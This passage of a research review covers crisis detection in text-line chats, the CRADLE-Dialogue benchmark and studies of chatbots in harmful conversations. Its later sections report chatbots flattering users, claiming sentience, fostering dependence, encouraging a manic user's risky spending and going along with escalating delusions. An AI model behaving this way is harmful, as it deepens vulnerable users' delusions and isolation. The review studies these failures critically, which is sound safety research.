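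The threshold is low because clinicians, managers and data scientists at the company agreed that missing a crisis was 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Under the formula given earlier for conversation warnings, that ratio would justify an alarm at any probability above 1/21, or 4.8%, if the model's probabilities were accurate. The researchers set the threshold even lower because 1% gave the lowest weighted total of errors on their training data.

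In October 2022, the system processed 102,471 messages, of which about one in 200 was a crisis. It raised about 25 alarms a day, and 16 or 17 of them were correct, a precision of 66%. The regression caught 97.5% of the crises that passed the filter. Recall for the whole system was either 97% or 93%, because the article gives the number of crises that the filter missed as both 4 and 28. Both recall figures may be too high, since a missed crisis was counted only if staff later noticed it.

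These results are far better than Sahar's, largely because the task is easier. Most of the non-crisis messages were routine, like one thanking the company for arranging a meeting. In an earlier test, many of the non-crisis messages came from patients in the week before a crisis, and the AUC was 0.82 instead of 0.98, with a false positive rate of 88%. Changing the proportion of crises cannot by itself change an AUC, so the difference must come mainly from how hard the messages were to tell apart.

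Cerebral's definition of a crisis was also much broader, covering suicidal thoughts, self-injury, domestic violence, thoughts of killing someone else, and ambiguous messages such as "I'm so depressed". Expressed distress therefore helps Cerebral decide which messages a specialist should read, whereas at Sahar it was associated with a lower chance of an emergency.

Before the company introduced the system, it took over 9 hours on average to respond to chat messages. Afterwards, the daily median time for a specialist to review a crisis message was between 8 and 13 minutes. The comparison exaggerates the improvement if a few very long waits raised the earlier average, because such waits hardly affect a median. The study also had no comparison group. Even so, delivering urgent messages within minutes is very likely to be faster than leaving them to wait among routine ones. Nearly all of the remaining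 delay came before the alert, which specialists reviewed within about a minute. The study did not measure whether faster review prevented any harm.

### The chats that a text line's model missed

At SafeUT, a text line in the western United States, licensed counsellors rate suicide risk at the end of each chat. In *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk among text-based crisis counseling encounters*, Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on whole chats to reproduce these ratings. They used 5,992 chats and combined moderate risk, high risk and emergency referrals into one "higher risk" group, which made up 14.7% of the total.

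| Model | AUC | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.90 | 62.0% | 7.1% | 59.5% |
| Regression on words and word pairs | 0.88 | 39.5% | 2.2% | 75.6% |

The network and the regression have almost the same AUC, but the network missed 38% of the higher-risk chats and the regression missed 60%. The regression missed more because it flagged fewer chats, and a lower threshold would probably have brought its recall close to the network's. A service that wants to find people in danger can't rely on an AUC of 0.90 without checking how many cases its chosen threshold misses.

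Four reviewers examined the network's errors in its best run. Of the 32 higher-risk chats it had missed, 24 included some discussion of suicide, and in 20 the person's original problem had been resolved by the end. The reviewers judged 15 of the 32 to be lower risk, as the network had, which leaves 17 clear misses. According to the article's table, they also judged 13 of the 33 false alarms to be higher risk, although the article's text implies a larger number.

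If the reviewers' verdicts replaced the counsellors' ratings, recall would rise from about 64% to about 80% in this run. That estimate favours the model, because the reviewers looked only at chats where the model and the counsellor had disagreed, and so did not look for cases that both had missed. Counsellors could also know about a person's earlier chats, which were not in the transcripts that the reviewers and the model had.

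Broadbent and colleagues then plotted the network's risk estimate after each message in three chats. The estimate jumped when one person wrote "I want to kill myself" and rose when a distressed person stopped replying. In one of the missed cases, it was higher while the person was distressed and suicidal, then fell as the conversation became casual. The counsellor still rated the chat as higher risk, because SafeUT's ratings are meant to reflect the whole conversation.

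Of these systems, SafeUT's comes closest to tracking change over time, but its curve shows risk estimates, not emotion scores. The system also illustrates the danger of dropping an alarm when the tone improves. On Reddit, a calmer final forecast often suggests that a quarrel has ended, but a person who has described a suicide plan may still need help after twenty minutes of friendly conversation. A crisis monitor should therefore probably keep the alarm active until someone has checked on them.

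### Predicting an emergency during the chat

In *Text Psychometrics*, Low, Mair and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before a Crisis Text Line chat ended, whether it would lead to an emergency intervention. Their model uses how closely any clause in the conversation resembles typical expressions of 49 known risk factors, and how much each person writes. The test set had 206 chats that led to an emergency intervention and 2,152 in which the texter expressed a wish to die but had no plan, means or timeframe.

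The researchers tested the model on the first 28, 43 and 64 messages and on the whole chat. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.52 after 28 messages to 0.62 with the whole chat. Guessing would score the base rate, which is 9% according to the sizes of the two groups but 22% according to the study's chart, so it is unclear how much better the model is than guessing.

Low and colleagues conclude that three quarters of a conversation is enough for nearly full performance, which could allow earlier alerts to supervisors. They chose cut-offs of 28, 43 and 64 messages because a quarter, a half and three quarters of the training chats, respectively, were no longer than that. The result is less impressive than it sounds because most chats were already complete by message 64. The score after 28 messages is better evidence of early warning, although even that includes the full text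 of the shortest quarter of chats.

The comparison is also easier than a supervisor's real decision. To separate the highest-risk group more clearly, Low and colleagues left out people who had a plan or access to means but did not need an emergency intervention. A supervisor would find these people the hardest to tell apart from emergencies.

Mentions of lethal means contributed most to the predictions, about 28 times as much as hopelessness. This is partly due to the design, because counsellors ask about means and the comparison group consisted of people without them. Other drugs and overdose came second, and how much the texter wrote relative to the counsellor came third. Depressed mood came sixth, but the measure shows only how much the model used a feature, not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk, so depressed mood could have worked in the same direction as at Sahar. Language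 about active suicidal planning came only 18th, perhaps because it overlaps with mentions of means.

The four main systems differ in how much of a conversation they use:

| Service | Input | What the model identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Sahar | Whole chats, with separate models for earlier points | Referral to police or child protection |
| Cerebral | Single messages | Messages that a crisis specialist should review |
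| SafeUT | Whole chats, with estimates after each message for three examples | Moderate or higher risk in the counsellor's rating |
| Crisis Text Line | First 28, 43 or 64 messages, or the whole chat | Emergency intervention |

None of these studies uses the change in a person's affect as an input, so they cannot show whether it would improve on explicit statements. They do show that concrete details about plans and means can matter more than how distressed someone sounds. Affective trajectories would have to help identify the people whom those details miss, such as someone who never mentions a plan. These datasets are poorly suited to testing that, because such a person would seldom be labeled as an emergency. The labels also apply to whole chats or isolated messages, so they do not show where in a conversation the first sign of danger appeared.

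## CRADLE-Dialogue: locating the message where risk first appears

To judge whether a system detects danger in time, researchers need to know which message first revealed it. *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations* (Byun, Lott and colleagues, 2026) introduced CRADLE-Dialogue, a set of 600 dialogues in which clinicians labelled the turns where a crisis first emerged.

GPT-5 wrote the synthetic dialogues from real Reddit posts that Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) had collected for *CRADLE Bench*, mostly from forums about suicide, self-harm, abuse and depression. It rewrote each post as a conversation between the person who posted it, called the user, and a listener. The listener could be a friend, therapist, teacher, doctor, authority figure or fellow forum member, but never an AI assistant. The dialogues average 15 turns each. Of the 8,975 turns in total, 4,527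 are user turns.

### Alert and Confirm

The clinicians labeled the first ambiguous sign of a possible crisis as an Alert, and the first turn where the type of crisis is clear as a Confirm. There are seven types: active suicidal thoughts, passive suicidal thoughts, self-harm, domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment and child abuse. Both labels also record whether the crisis is ongoing or past.

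In one dialogue, a user asks whether old cuts and scars still itch after they heal. The clinicians labelled this message an Alert for a past crisis, because the scars could have many causes. The listener asks about the scars, and the user replies that some are years old and suddenly itch badly. Two messages later, the user admits to scratching them sometimes and mentions hating to be reminded of "that whole phase". The clinicians labelled this message a Confirm for past self-harm, although the user never says outright how the cuts happened.

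Alert is the label closest to a forecast, and 203 of the 226 dialogues with an Alert also have a Confirm. That 90% is weak evidence about real conversations, because GPT-5 had instructions to reveal a crisis in most of the dialogues. Of the 417 dialogues with a Confirm, 214 have no Alert, so in about half of them the clinicians marked no earlier hint that a monitor could have used.

Emotional tone is a poor guide to where the Alerts are, because the labelling rules exclude general distress. In one example from the instructions for the models, a user is exhausted by a former partner spreading rumours and wants it to stop. This message gets no label. Another user can't get rid of "the thought" every night and is tired of it all, which gets an Alert. The two messages would probably have similar valence scores, but the rumours explain the first user's exhaustion, while it is not yet clear what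 the second user's thought is.

### Scoring by message and by dialogue

Each model had to label the user's latest message, given the conversation so far and its own earlier labels. Byun and colleagues scored the results with F1 and recall, counting labels instead of whole conversations. With C correct labels, W wrong ones and M missed ones,

F1 = 2C / (2C + W + M)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, or 0 to 100 as a percentage. It excludes messages that a model correctly leaves unlabelled, which matters because at least 84% of the users' messages have no label. A system that never labelled anything would be right about all of those messages but have an F1 of 0.

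In the dialogue about scars, Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave a Confirm for past self-harm at the first message and nothing afterwards, since the instructions forbid labelling the same event twice. Message-level scoring requires each label to be on exactly the right turn, so Gemini has no correct labels, one wrong and two missed, for an F1 of 0. Dialogue-level scoring ignores position, so Gemini's Confirm is correct and only the Alert is missing, for an F1 of 2 / (2 + 0 + 1), or 0.67.

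The paper also shows the output of five other models for this dialogue, none of which labelled anything. Counting errors by message, each of these models made two and Gemini made three, but only Gemini flagged the self-harm.

The table shows micro F1, which pools the labels from all 600 dialogues before calculating the score. The last column leaves out the Alerts.

| Model | By message | By dialogue | By dialogue, Confirms only |
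|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.9 | 70.1 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.1 | 68.6 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained for the task | 51.3 | 68.9 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.9 | 67.0 | 73.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.2 | 63.2 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8 | 63.4 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33.0 | 61.4 | 66.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30.7 | 53.8 | 60.0 |

Of the 15 models tested, Claude scores highest and Gemma lowest in both of the first two columns. The abstract's range, from the mid-40s to the high 60s, fits neither column. It is uncertain which versions of Claude and Gemini produced these scores, because the paper's appendix names Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro instead.

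Models scored lower by message than by dialogue, and Byun and colleagues conclude that finding when risk emerges is much harder than recognising that it exists. But the dialogue scores also depend on whether a model identifies the right type of crisis, judges correctly whether it is past or ongoing, and gives an Alert where the clinicians did. Claude, the best model, had a recall of 77% by dialogue and 63% by message. It therefore put about 14% of the labels on the wrong message and missed another 23% altogether, so wrong or missing labels were a bigger problem for it than misplaced ones.

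The scoring also treats a label that is one message late the same as one that is ten messages late, even though a monitor's one-message delay could be harmless and a ten-message delay disastrous.

The models differ more in their false alarms. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest message-level recall, at 65%, but it also flagged 24.5% of the messages the clinicians had left unlabelled. Its F1 and recall imply that about 22% of its labels were correct, compared with 52% of Claude's.

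Models score higher on single posts than on dialogues. In *CRADLE Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 both scored about 85 on the original Reddit posts. Posts have no Alerts, so the fairest comparison is with the Confirms-only column for dialogues, where newer versions of both models score about 10 points lower. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, because a correct verdict of "no crisis" counted as a hit for posts, as the totals in *CRADLE Bench* show, but earns no credit in the dialogues.

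### Where the models go wrong

Alerts were among the hardest labels for every model. Claude's message-level F1 was 49 for ongoing Alerts and 73 for ongoing active suicidal thoughts, which involve a stated method, intent or preparation. Explicit plans are relatively easy to find, as they were in the crisis services' own chats.

Models often confirm a crisis too early. In a dialogue set at a doctor's surgery, a patient complains that bandages are rubbing. Asked what happened, the patient mentions a mix of old and fresh lines and a girlfriend who helped to cover them up. The clinicians labelled this an Alert because the patient had not said what caused the wounds. Five of the six models shown labelled it a Confirm for ongoing self-harm. Across the whole dataset, Gemini missed 99 of the 237 Alerts entirely and labelled another 58 as a specific type of crisis.

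Early confirmation is a serious error under the benchmark's rules, but it is often minor in practice because someone should check on the patient in either case. It would matter more if a Confirm led to an automatic response, such as a call to the police.

Models also miss past crises that users only imply. One user announces being "officially 100 days clean today". The clinicians labelled this an Alert for a past crisis, because a recovery milestone implies an earlier problem. All six models left it unlabelled, which is defensible, since "clean" often refers to drugs, and drug use is not among the seven crisis types. The message is also proud and hopeful, so a monitor that tracks emotion would probably show a rising trajectory where the clinicians saw a warning sign.

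In the third type of error, models confuse past and present. In one conversation, a user wants to report something and regrets not having called the police before. After a few questions, the user says that an ex "was abusing me". The clinicians judged the abuse to be ongoing, but all six models labelled it as past. Byun and colleagues attribute this to the models' reliance on verb tense. The case is debatable, since the word "ex" also suggests that the abuse is past, but whether abuse is ongoing affects how urgently someone needs help.

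### A smaller model trained for the task

Byun and colleagues also trained a specialised version of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They had GPT-5 turn 3,058 more Reddit posts into dialogues and insert the Alert and Confirm labels as it wrote, so no clinician had to label the turns.

Training raised message-level F1 from 43.8 to 51.3 and dialogue-level F1 from 63.4 to 68.9. The specialised model beat GPT-5.1 on both measures and had the highest score of all for Confirms alone. It also found 45% of ongoing Alerts, up from 27%. But training hardly reduced the confusion between past and present. The model labelled 20% of ongoing domestic violence as past, down from 23%, a difference of about one case.

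The comparison with the general models is biased towards the specialised model, because GPT-5 wrote both its training dialogues and the test dialogues from the same kinds of posts. The specialised model may have learned how GPT-5 tends to reveal a crisis. The training posts may also have been unusually clear, since their number matches the set in *CRADLE Bench* on which all three language models had agreed.

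The model still has the practical advantage of being available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so a crisis service that can't send its conversations to an outside company could run it on its own computers.

### How far clinicians agree

Four clinicians labelled the dialogues: two licensed psychologists, a postdoctoral resident and a clinical social worker. They worked in two pairs, and the members of each pair independently labelled the same 300 dialogues.

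The two clinicians agreed on every turn in 323 of the 600 dialogues. That figure probably overstates how well they agreed, because 160 dialogues ended up with no labels and many of these must have been easy. If all 160 were among the 323, the clinicians fully agreed on only 163 of the other 440, or 37%.

A third clinician reviewed the 277 disputed dialogues, which settled 132 of them by majority. A senior psychologist decided the remaining 145, so for nearly a quarter of all the dialogues, one expert chose the turn marked as correct. In 59 of those 145, at least two clinicians had chosen the same labels but placed them on different turns. People therefore also find it harder to say when a risk appeared than what it was.

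F1 can also measure how well two clinicians agree, by treating one clinician's labels as correct and scoring the other's against them. Averaged across labels, F1 was about 75 for one pair of clinicians and between 52 and 55 for the other. Claude's average against the final labels was 56. The comparison is rough, because the pairs labelled different dialogues and the final labels combine several opinions, but it suggests that Claude agrees with the experts about as well as the less consistent pair agreed with each other. This is weaker agreement than "expert-level" in the paper's title might imply.

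### What GPT-5 decided

The disagreements are at least about what the text means, but a deeper problem is that most of the evidence appears where GPT-5 placed it. A Reddit post usually tells the whole story at once. To spread it over a conversation, the researchers instructed GPT-5 to reveal the crisis in turns 1 to 3, in turns 4 to 6, or later, chosen at random. This ensures that the timing varies, but it doesn't reproduce how real people disclose a crisis, since some hint at it for weeks and others never disclose it.

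Adding affect scores to the dataset, which Byun and colleagues did not try, would run into the same problem. A fall in valence before a Confirm would show how GPT-5 portrays a person approaching a disclosure. Gong and colleagues found that synthetic crisis chats poorly reproduce the emotional patterns of real ones.

Crises are also far too common in the dataset. About 73% of the dialogues and up to 16% of the users' messages have at least one label. For *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) had psychologists play patients in conversations with an AI therapist. Other psychologists found signs of current risk in 25.4% of those conversations but only 3.7% of the patients' messages. Even these figures are probably high, because the researchers asked for high-risk conversations as well as low-risk ones.

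### Late alarms and newer models

In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) measured the delay that CRADLE-Dialogue's scores leave out. They tested a purpose-built detector from Sword Health, the health company where most of them work. A small classifier checks each user message in the context of the conversation and passes anything it flags to GPT-5 for review. The 662 test conversations are again synthetic, with simulated patients whose stories come from *CRADLE Bench* posts. Three to five psychologists labelled every patient message in each conversation.

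| | By conversation | By message |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 92% | 57% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 4% |
| F1 | 92 | 67 |

The gap between the two columns is even wider than Claude's, but much of it may not matter. The detector had to flag every message that showed risk, whereas a monitor that has already raised an alarm doesn't need to catch the next risky message. A message also counted as risky if even one psychologist judged it so, which adds doubtful cases.

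The delay before the first flag is more informative. On average, the detector first flagged risk 1.9 turns after the psychologists did. The median delay was zero, so the detector was on time in a typical conversation, and long delays in a minority of conversations raised the average. The psychologists often chose the same turn as one another, and differed by about two turns when they didn't. Areias and colleagues still want to reduce the detector's delay.

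According to the supplement by Areias and colleagues, 80% of flags in the study's data were correct. If risk appeared in only 3.7% of messages, as in *MindGuard*, about 35% of flags would be correct at the same recall and false positive rate.

No results on CRADLE-Dialogue appear to be public for models released later in 2026. The nearest evidence is from *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which tested 25 models, including newer ones such as Claude Fable 5.1, on simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote criteria for what a good reply should recognise about the crisis. The median model met 82.5% of these and the best met 93.3%. The scores cover only the last reply in each conversation, and nearly all the conversations had one or three user messages, so they don't measure how early a model would notice a danger that emerged slowly.

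Rein and colleagues also tried to measure safety turn by turn. Three clinicians rated 492 replies from AI assistants, but their agreement was close to chance (a kappa of about 0.03), and the researchers withdrew the ratings. The same clinicians reached a kappa of 0.64 when they applied specific criteria to the final replies. They were rating the assistant's replies, not the user's risk, so their disagreement does not directly undermine CRADLE-Dialogue's labels. It does suggest that a turn-by-turn benchmark needs narrow questions, such as whether a message is the first explicit mention of self-harm, rather than a general rating of how safe each turn is.

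## Simulated and real chatbot users: how conversations with AI become harmful

When one speaker is an AI assistant, its replies can make a conversation harmful. The company that runs the assistant can change those replies, whereas a crisis service can't change what a texter says. A safety monitor could therefore check the user's messages, the assistant's replies or both.

Suppose Dana, who is entering a manic episode, tells a chatbot that she has slept three hours since Friday, feels wonderful and will put her savings into a shop tomorrow. The chatbot replies, "Trust yourself. You're ready." A monitor would need to assess her message and the reply together to detect the danger, because her mood would score as positive and the reply alone would look like ordinary encouragement.

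Harmful conversations with AI could affect many people. In a UK survey cited in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), 33% of 2,028 people said they used AI assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) suggests, based on a simulation, that a chatbot's agreement can be enough to mislead someone. The simulated user weighed evidence perfectly, started out undecided about a claim and talked to a chatbot for 100 rounds. The user almost never became convinced of something false when the chatbot was impartial, but did so more often as the chatbot more frequently told the user what the user already seemed to believe. The researchers chose plausible settings for the simulation but did not measure them, so the result shows how a chatbot could lead someone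 to a false belief but not how common this is.

### Ten turns with a simulated patient

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots: Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama 3.1 70B. Newer models have since superseded all of them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. Each user had one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six aims, such as getting permission for a risky action or becoming close to the chatbot. Each chatbot had three conversations with each of the 30 combinations, for a total of 810. A conversation lasted up to ten turns, where a turn is a user's message and the chatbot's reply. A Claude model then rated every reply from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

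The rise in concerning behaviour over the turns, steepest with simulated mania and psychosis, also depended on the user's aim. It came earlier and was sharper when the user wanted dependence on the chatbot or praise for an extreme mental state. The researchers sorted the conversations into four shapes:

- **Low risk:** the ratings hardly rose.
- **Gradual escalation:** they rose from turn to turn.
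- **Early escalation:** they rose after the first turn and stayed high.
- **Recovery:** they rose and then fell.

These shapes overlap considerably. Using four groups gave a separation score of 0.32, where 1 means fully distinct groups. This was the best score for any number of groups from three to ten.

The simulated users had instructions to provoke a safety failure and may have pushed harder in later turns, so the rise doesn't prove that chatbots become harmful on their own as a conversation gets longer. A rise also isn't inevitable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02, almost the lowest possible score. GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest score. Claude models played the users and did the rating, so they may have favoured Claude, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had the lowest score (1.9) when GPT-5 took over both roles.

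To check the automatic ratings, 27 doctors made 488 ratings of single exchanges. A doctor's ratings correlated at 0.49 with the model's, slightly higher than the 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange. Neither figure is high, but if the doctors' disagreements are random, even a perfect judge would correlate with one doctor at only √0.41, or about 0.64.

The doctors may not have been experts in mental health, since none of the ten who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. They also saw each exchange without the rest of the conversation, so their ratings support the scores for individual replies more than they support the four shapes. One of the researchers, a psychiatrist, rated a third of the conversations, each as a whole, and agreed with the model more closely than the doctors did (0.73).

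The automatic turn ratings also did not account for the earlier conversation. A tenth reassurance in a row might therefore get the same score as the first, even if the repetition makes it harmful.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether changing one message could change what followed. They took the first reply that scored 7 or more, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored 0.41 points lower on average than in the original. The improvement is small on a ten-point scale, but it did not fade significantly. Rewriting the user's message just before the concerning reply also made that reply safer. Each speaker influences the other, and a company can intervene by changing the chatbot's replies without changing the user's behaviour.

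### Thirty days of growing delusion

A chatbot can recognise that someone is becoming unwell and still fail to protect them. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent the same 30 messages, one for each day, to 15 models. The imaginary user begins with work stress and a question about online privacy. By day 3 he has trouble sleeping and keeps thinking someone is watching him through his devices. He later suspects that hidden forces are influencing his friends, coworkers and family, and the chatbot becomes part of his delusion.

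Four psychology students rated the replies. The table gives the day each model first described the user's experiences as a possible mental health problem, the day it began doing so consistently, and when it first advised him to talk to chatbots less or stop.

| Model | First recognition | Consistent recognition | First advice to step away | Days with that advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 28 |
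| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 21 | Never | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 24 | Never | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21 | 22 | 21 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 22 | 27 | 22 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 25 | 28 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24 | 27 | 25 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 26 | Never | Never | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | Never | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | Never | Never | 0 |
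| DeepSeek-V3 | Never | Never | Never | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Never | Never | Never | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never | Never | Never | 0 |

All 15 models now have successors, so the table is a poor guide to current products. But it does show how much results can change from one version to the next. Claude Sonnet 4 never recognised the problem, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised it on day 6.

The two GPT-5.1 models recognised the crisis but kept presenting themselves as the person's helper. Sterna and colleagues argue that this could undermine the warning, because the user's trust in the chatbot was part of the delusion. Support and protective advice are compatible, though, since Claude Opus 4.5 offered nearly as much emotional support as the GPT-5.1 models and still, on 23 days, advised the user to step away. The comparison of support is tentative because the raters often disagreed about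 it.

The four models that never identified the problem became more supportive as the user got worse. A monitor that treated warm replies as a sign of safety would have rated these conversations as improving.

The researchers also tested an automatic measure of how closely each reply followed the user's latest message. They compared the reply's similarity to that day's message with its similarity to messages from other days. The four models that never recognised the crisis had the highest scores, and the Claude 4.5 models had the lowest. The measure would be flawed as an alarm because it responds to shared subject matter. A reply that refuted a delusion point by point could score as high as one that endorsed it.

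The study can't show that any model made the user worse, because his messages were the same whatever the model replied. Each model also had only one conversation, and another run might have produced different dates. There is also no correct day for recognition. The researchers call Claude Haiku 4.5's response on day 3 premature, because the user had reported only poor sleep and a fear of being watched. Tuning a monitor for the earliest warning would favour that response.

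### Good averages, dangerous replies

When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, many users complained that its successors had lost their empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) compared GPT-4o with two later models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. They wrote 14 ten-turn scripts about situations such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to an AI, and ran each script five times per model. An automatic judge scored all 2,100 replies out of 10.

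| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

OpenAI had deprecated GPT-4o and o4-mini by the time of the study, and newer models have since superseded GPT-5-mini. The differences in empathy were not statistically significant. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising crises but more likely to give advice that the judge considered unsafe.

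Some turns scored much lower than the conversation averages. In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis averaged 6.76 over the conversation but only 3.6 at turns 2 and 3, while GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8. In another script, a manipulative user pressed for unsafe medical advice, and o4-mini scored between 3 and 4 for five turns in a row. A monitor should therefore respond to the worst stretch of a conversation, since later good replies don't undo bad advice.

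Some of the falling curves are partly an effect of the scoring. If a conversation contains no sign of crisis yet, the model gets 10 for crisis recognition. In a script about a lonely retiree, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 at the first turn to 4 at the eighth. This drop doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse, because the first turns contained no signs of crisis for it to miss. It is more useful to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5-mini, which still scored 9.87 on the same messages.

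Keeman and Keeman's scores need checking because they came from a commercial tool from the first author's company, and the study had no human ratings to compare them with. The results for individual scripts are also uncertain because each script had only five runs.

### Danger can look like a good mood

A monitor that looks for worsening mood can detect danger only if people in danger feel or sound worse. Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Her*, asked 102 adults in Australia about their mood directly, which avoids the errors of scoring it from text. The participants chatted for a week with role-play characters on a research site modelled on Character.AI, a popular companion service. The site ran on GPT-4.1, an older model.

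Participants chose an emoji to show their mood when they logged in each day and again after five and ten minutes of chat. They also completed the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire, before the study week, at its end and a week later. The researchers divided them into four groups by their initial levels of depression, loneliness and social anxiety.

| Group | People | Mood within a day | Depression during the week of chats | Depression in the week after | Depression over both weeks |
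|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 57 | Rose | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Mainly anxious | 12 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Mild distress | 10 | Rose | Fell | Reported rise | Fell |
| High distress | 23 | Rose | Fell | No clear change | Fell |

Deng and colleagues conclude that short-term relief can hide later deterioration. Their strongest evidence is that depression rose in the mild-distress group after the chats stopped. They report a Z of 1.05 and a p-value of 0.040 for this rise, but that Z corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29, which is not significant. Both distressed groups also ended the study less depressed than they began.

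The chats may not have caused that improvement either. People who join a study when they feel unusually bad often feel better two weeks later anyway, and the study had no comparison group without a chatbot. The PHQ-8 normally asks about the previous two weeks, so the later scores cover overlapping periods.

The study still gives a reason to distrust mood changes within a single session. Between days 1 and 6, the anxious group's average mood fell from day to day but tended to rise slightly within each day. For example, a person whose mood rose from 3.0 to 3.6 on Monday and from 2.6 to 3.2 on Saturday would improve in both sessions while getting worse over the week. The evidence for this decline is weak because the researchers tested many combinations of days and the trend was no longer significant once they included day 7.

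Mood was also only weakly related to risky content. One user's mood fell from 5 to 3 when a character refused their request for sexual role-play. Another user's mood stayed at 4 while a character said he would choose death over prison. A company that used mood to judge its chatbot's replies could discourage appropriate refusals.

Even an accurate mood monitor can register a positive mood in three kinds of danger. One is mania, in which people may feel confident and energetic while sleeping little and taking risks, as Dana does. Her valence would fall if the chatbot urged her to wait before spending her savings, although that would be the better reply.

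Delusions can make people feel that they have discovered something or been chosen. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them. One user believed they had made discoveries in mathematics and physics and tried to found a church. Another declared love for the chatbot, believed they were being watched, and died by suicide while messaging it.

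More than 80% of the chatbots' messages in these logs were sycophantic, and in 21.2% the chatbot presented itself as sentient. Conversations tended to continue much longer after messages expressing romantic interest or friendship. Moore and colleagues note that such messages could encourage excessive use or result from it. The logs come only from people who were harmed, so they can't be used to estimate how often affectionate conversations are harmless.

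A user's dependence on a chatbot can sound like trust. The instructions for a simulated dependent user in *Lost in Delusion* (2026) include the line "i trust you more than anyone right now". The user also mentions ignoring a friend's call because they would rather talk to the chatbot. A valence score would probably register the affection in both remarks, but the warning sign is that the user is withdrawing from a friend.

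The assistant's tone can mislead a monitor in the same way. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika, a companion app, with simulated users who had conditions such as depression and eating disorders. An emotion classifier labelled 39.8% of Replika's 1,674 replies as curious and 20.7% as caring, and it found almost no anger or disgust. GPT-5 judged 15.2% of the replies harmful. Most of the harmful replies were supportive, such as "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you" to a withdrawn, depressed user.

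The harm rate is uncertain. GPT-5's labels matched the researchers' on 86.8% of a sample, but if that sample had the same mix as the full data, labeling every reply harmless would have been right about 85% of the time. The examples still show that a caring tone can accompany dangerous advice.

### Measuring the assistant's behaviour

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) argue against inferring harm from single turns, because an affectionate or flattering reply may be harmless once but harmful when a chatbot repeats it for weeks. Its effect also depends on the user's circumstances, which a monitor usually doesn't know. The doctors in the February audit had to judge harm from single exchanges, and their poor agreement supports this objection.

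Their alternative is to look for eight behaviours in the assistant's replies. The first four are claiming to be conscious, to have lived a human life, to have a body, or to feel emotions. The other four are asking the user to stay for the assistant's sake, presenting itself as better than human relationships, promising to agree whatever happens, and helping to violate someone's privacy. These behaviours are easier to define than harm, and the company controls them directly. Reading only the replies also reduces the need to label users' private messages.

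The researchers' preferred detector, which they call a cascade, works in three steps:

1. An embedding model converts the reply into a list of 3,072 numbers.
2. A logistic regression for each behaviour uses these numbers to pick out possible cases, with a low threshold so that it misses few.
3. A large language model judges each possible case three times, and the majority decides. The detector flags the reply only if both the regression and the language model find the behaviour.

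They trained the regressions on 47,062 replies that other models had generated for training, then tested the detectors against one person's labels. The figures are averages over the eight behaviours.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression alone | 76% | 74% | 74% |
| Language model alone | 80% | 78% | 77% |
| Cascade | 86% | 76% | 79% |

The cascade's main advantage over using the language model alone is that it needs fewer language-model judgements. It needed 73% fewer on the test replies and 97% fewer on a sample from WildChat, a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. Its precision could be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the test replies to include enough examples of each behaviour.

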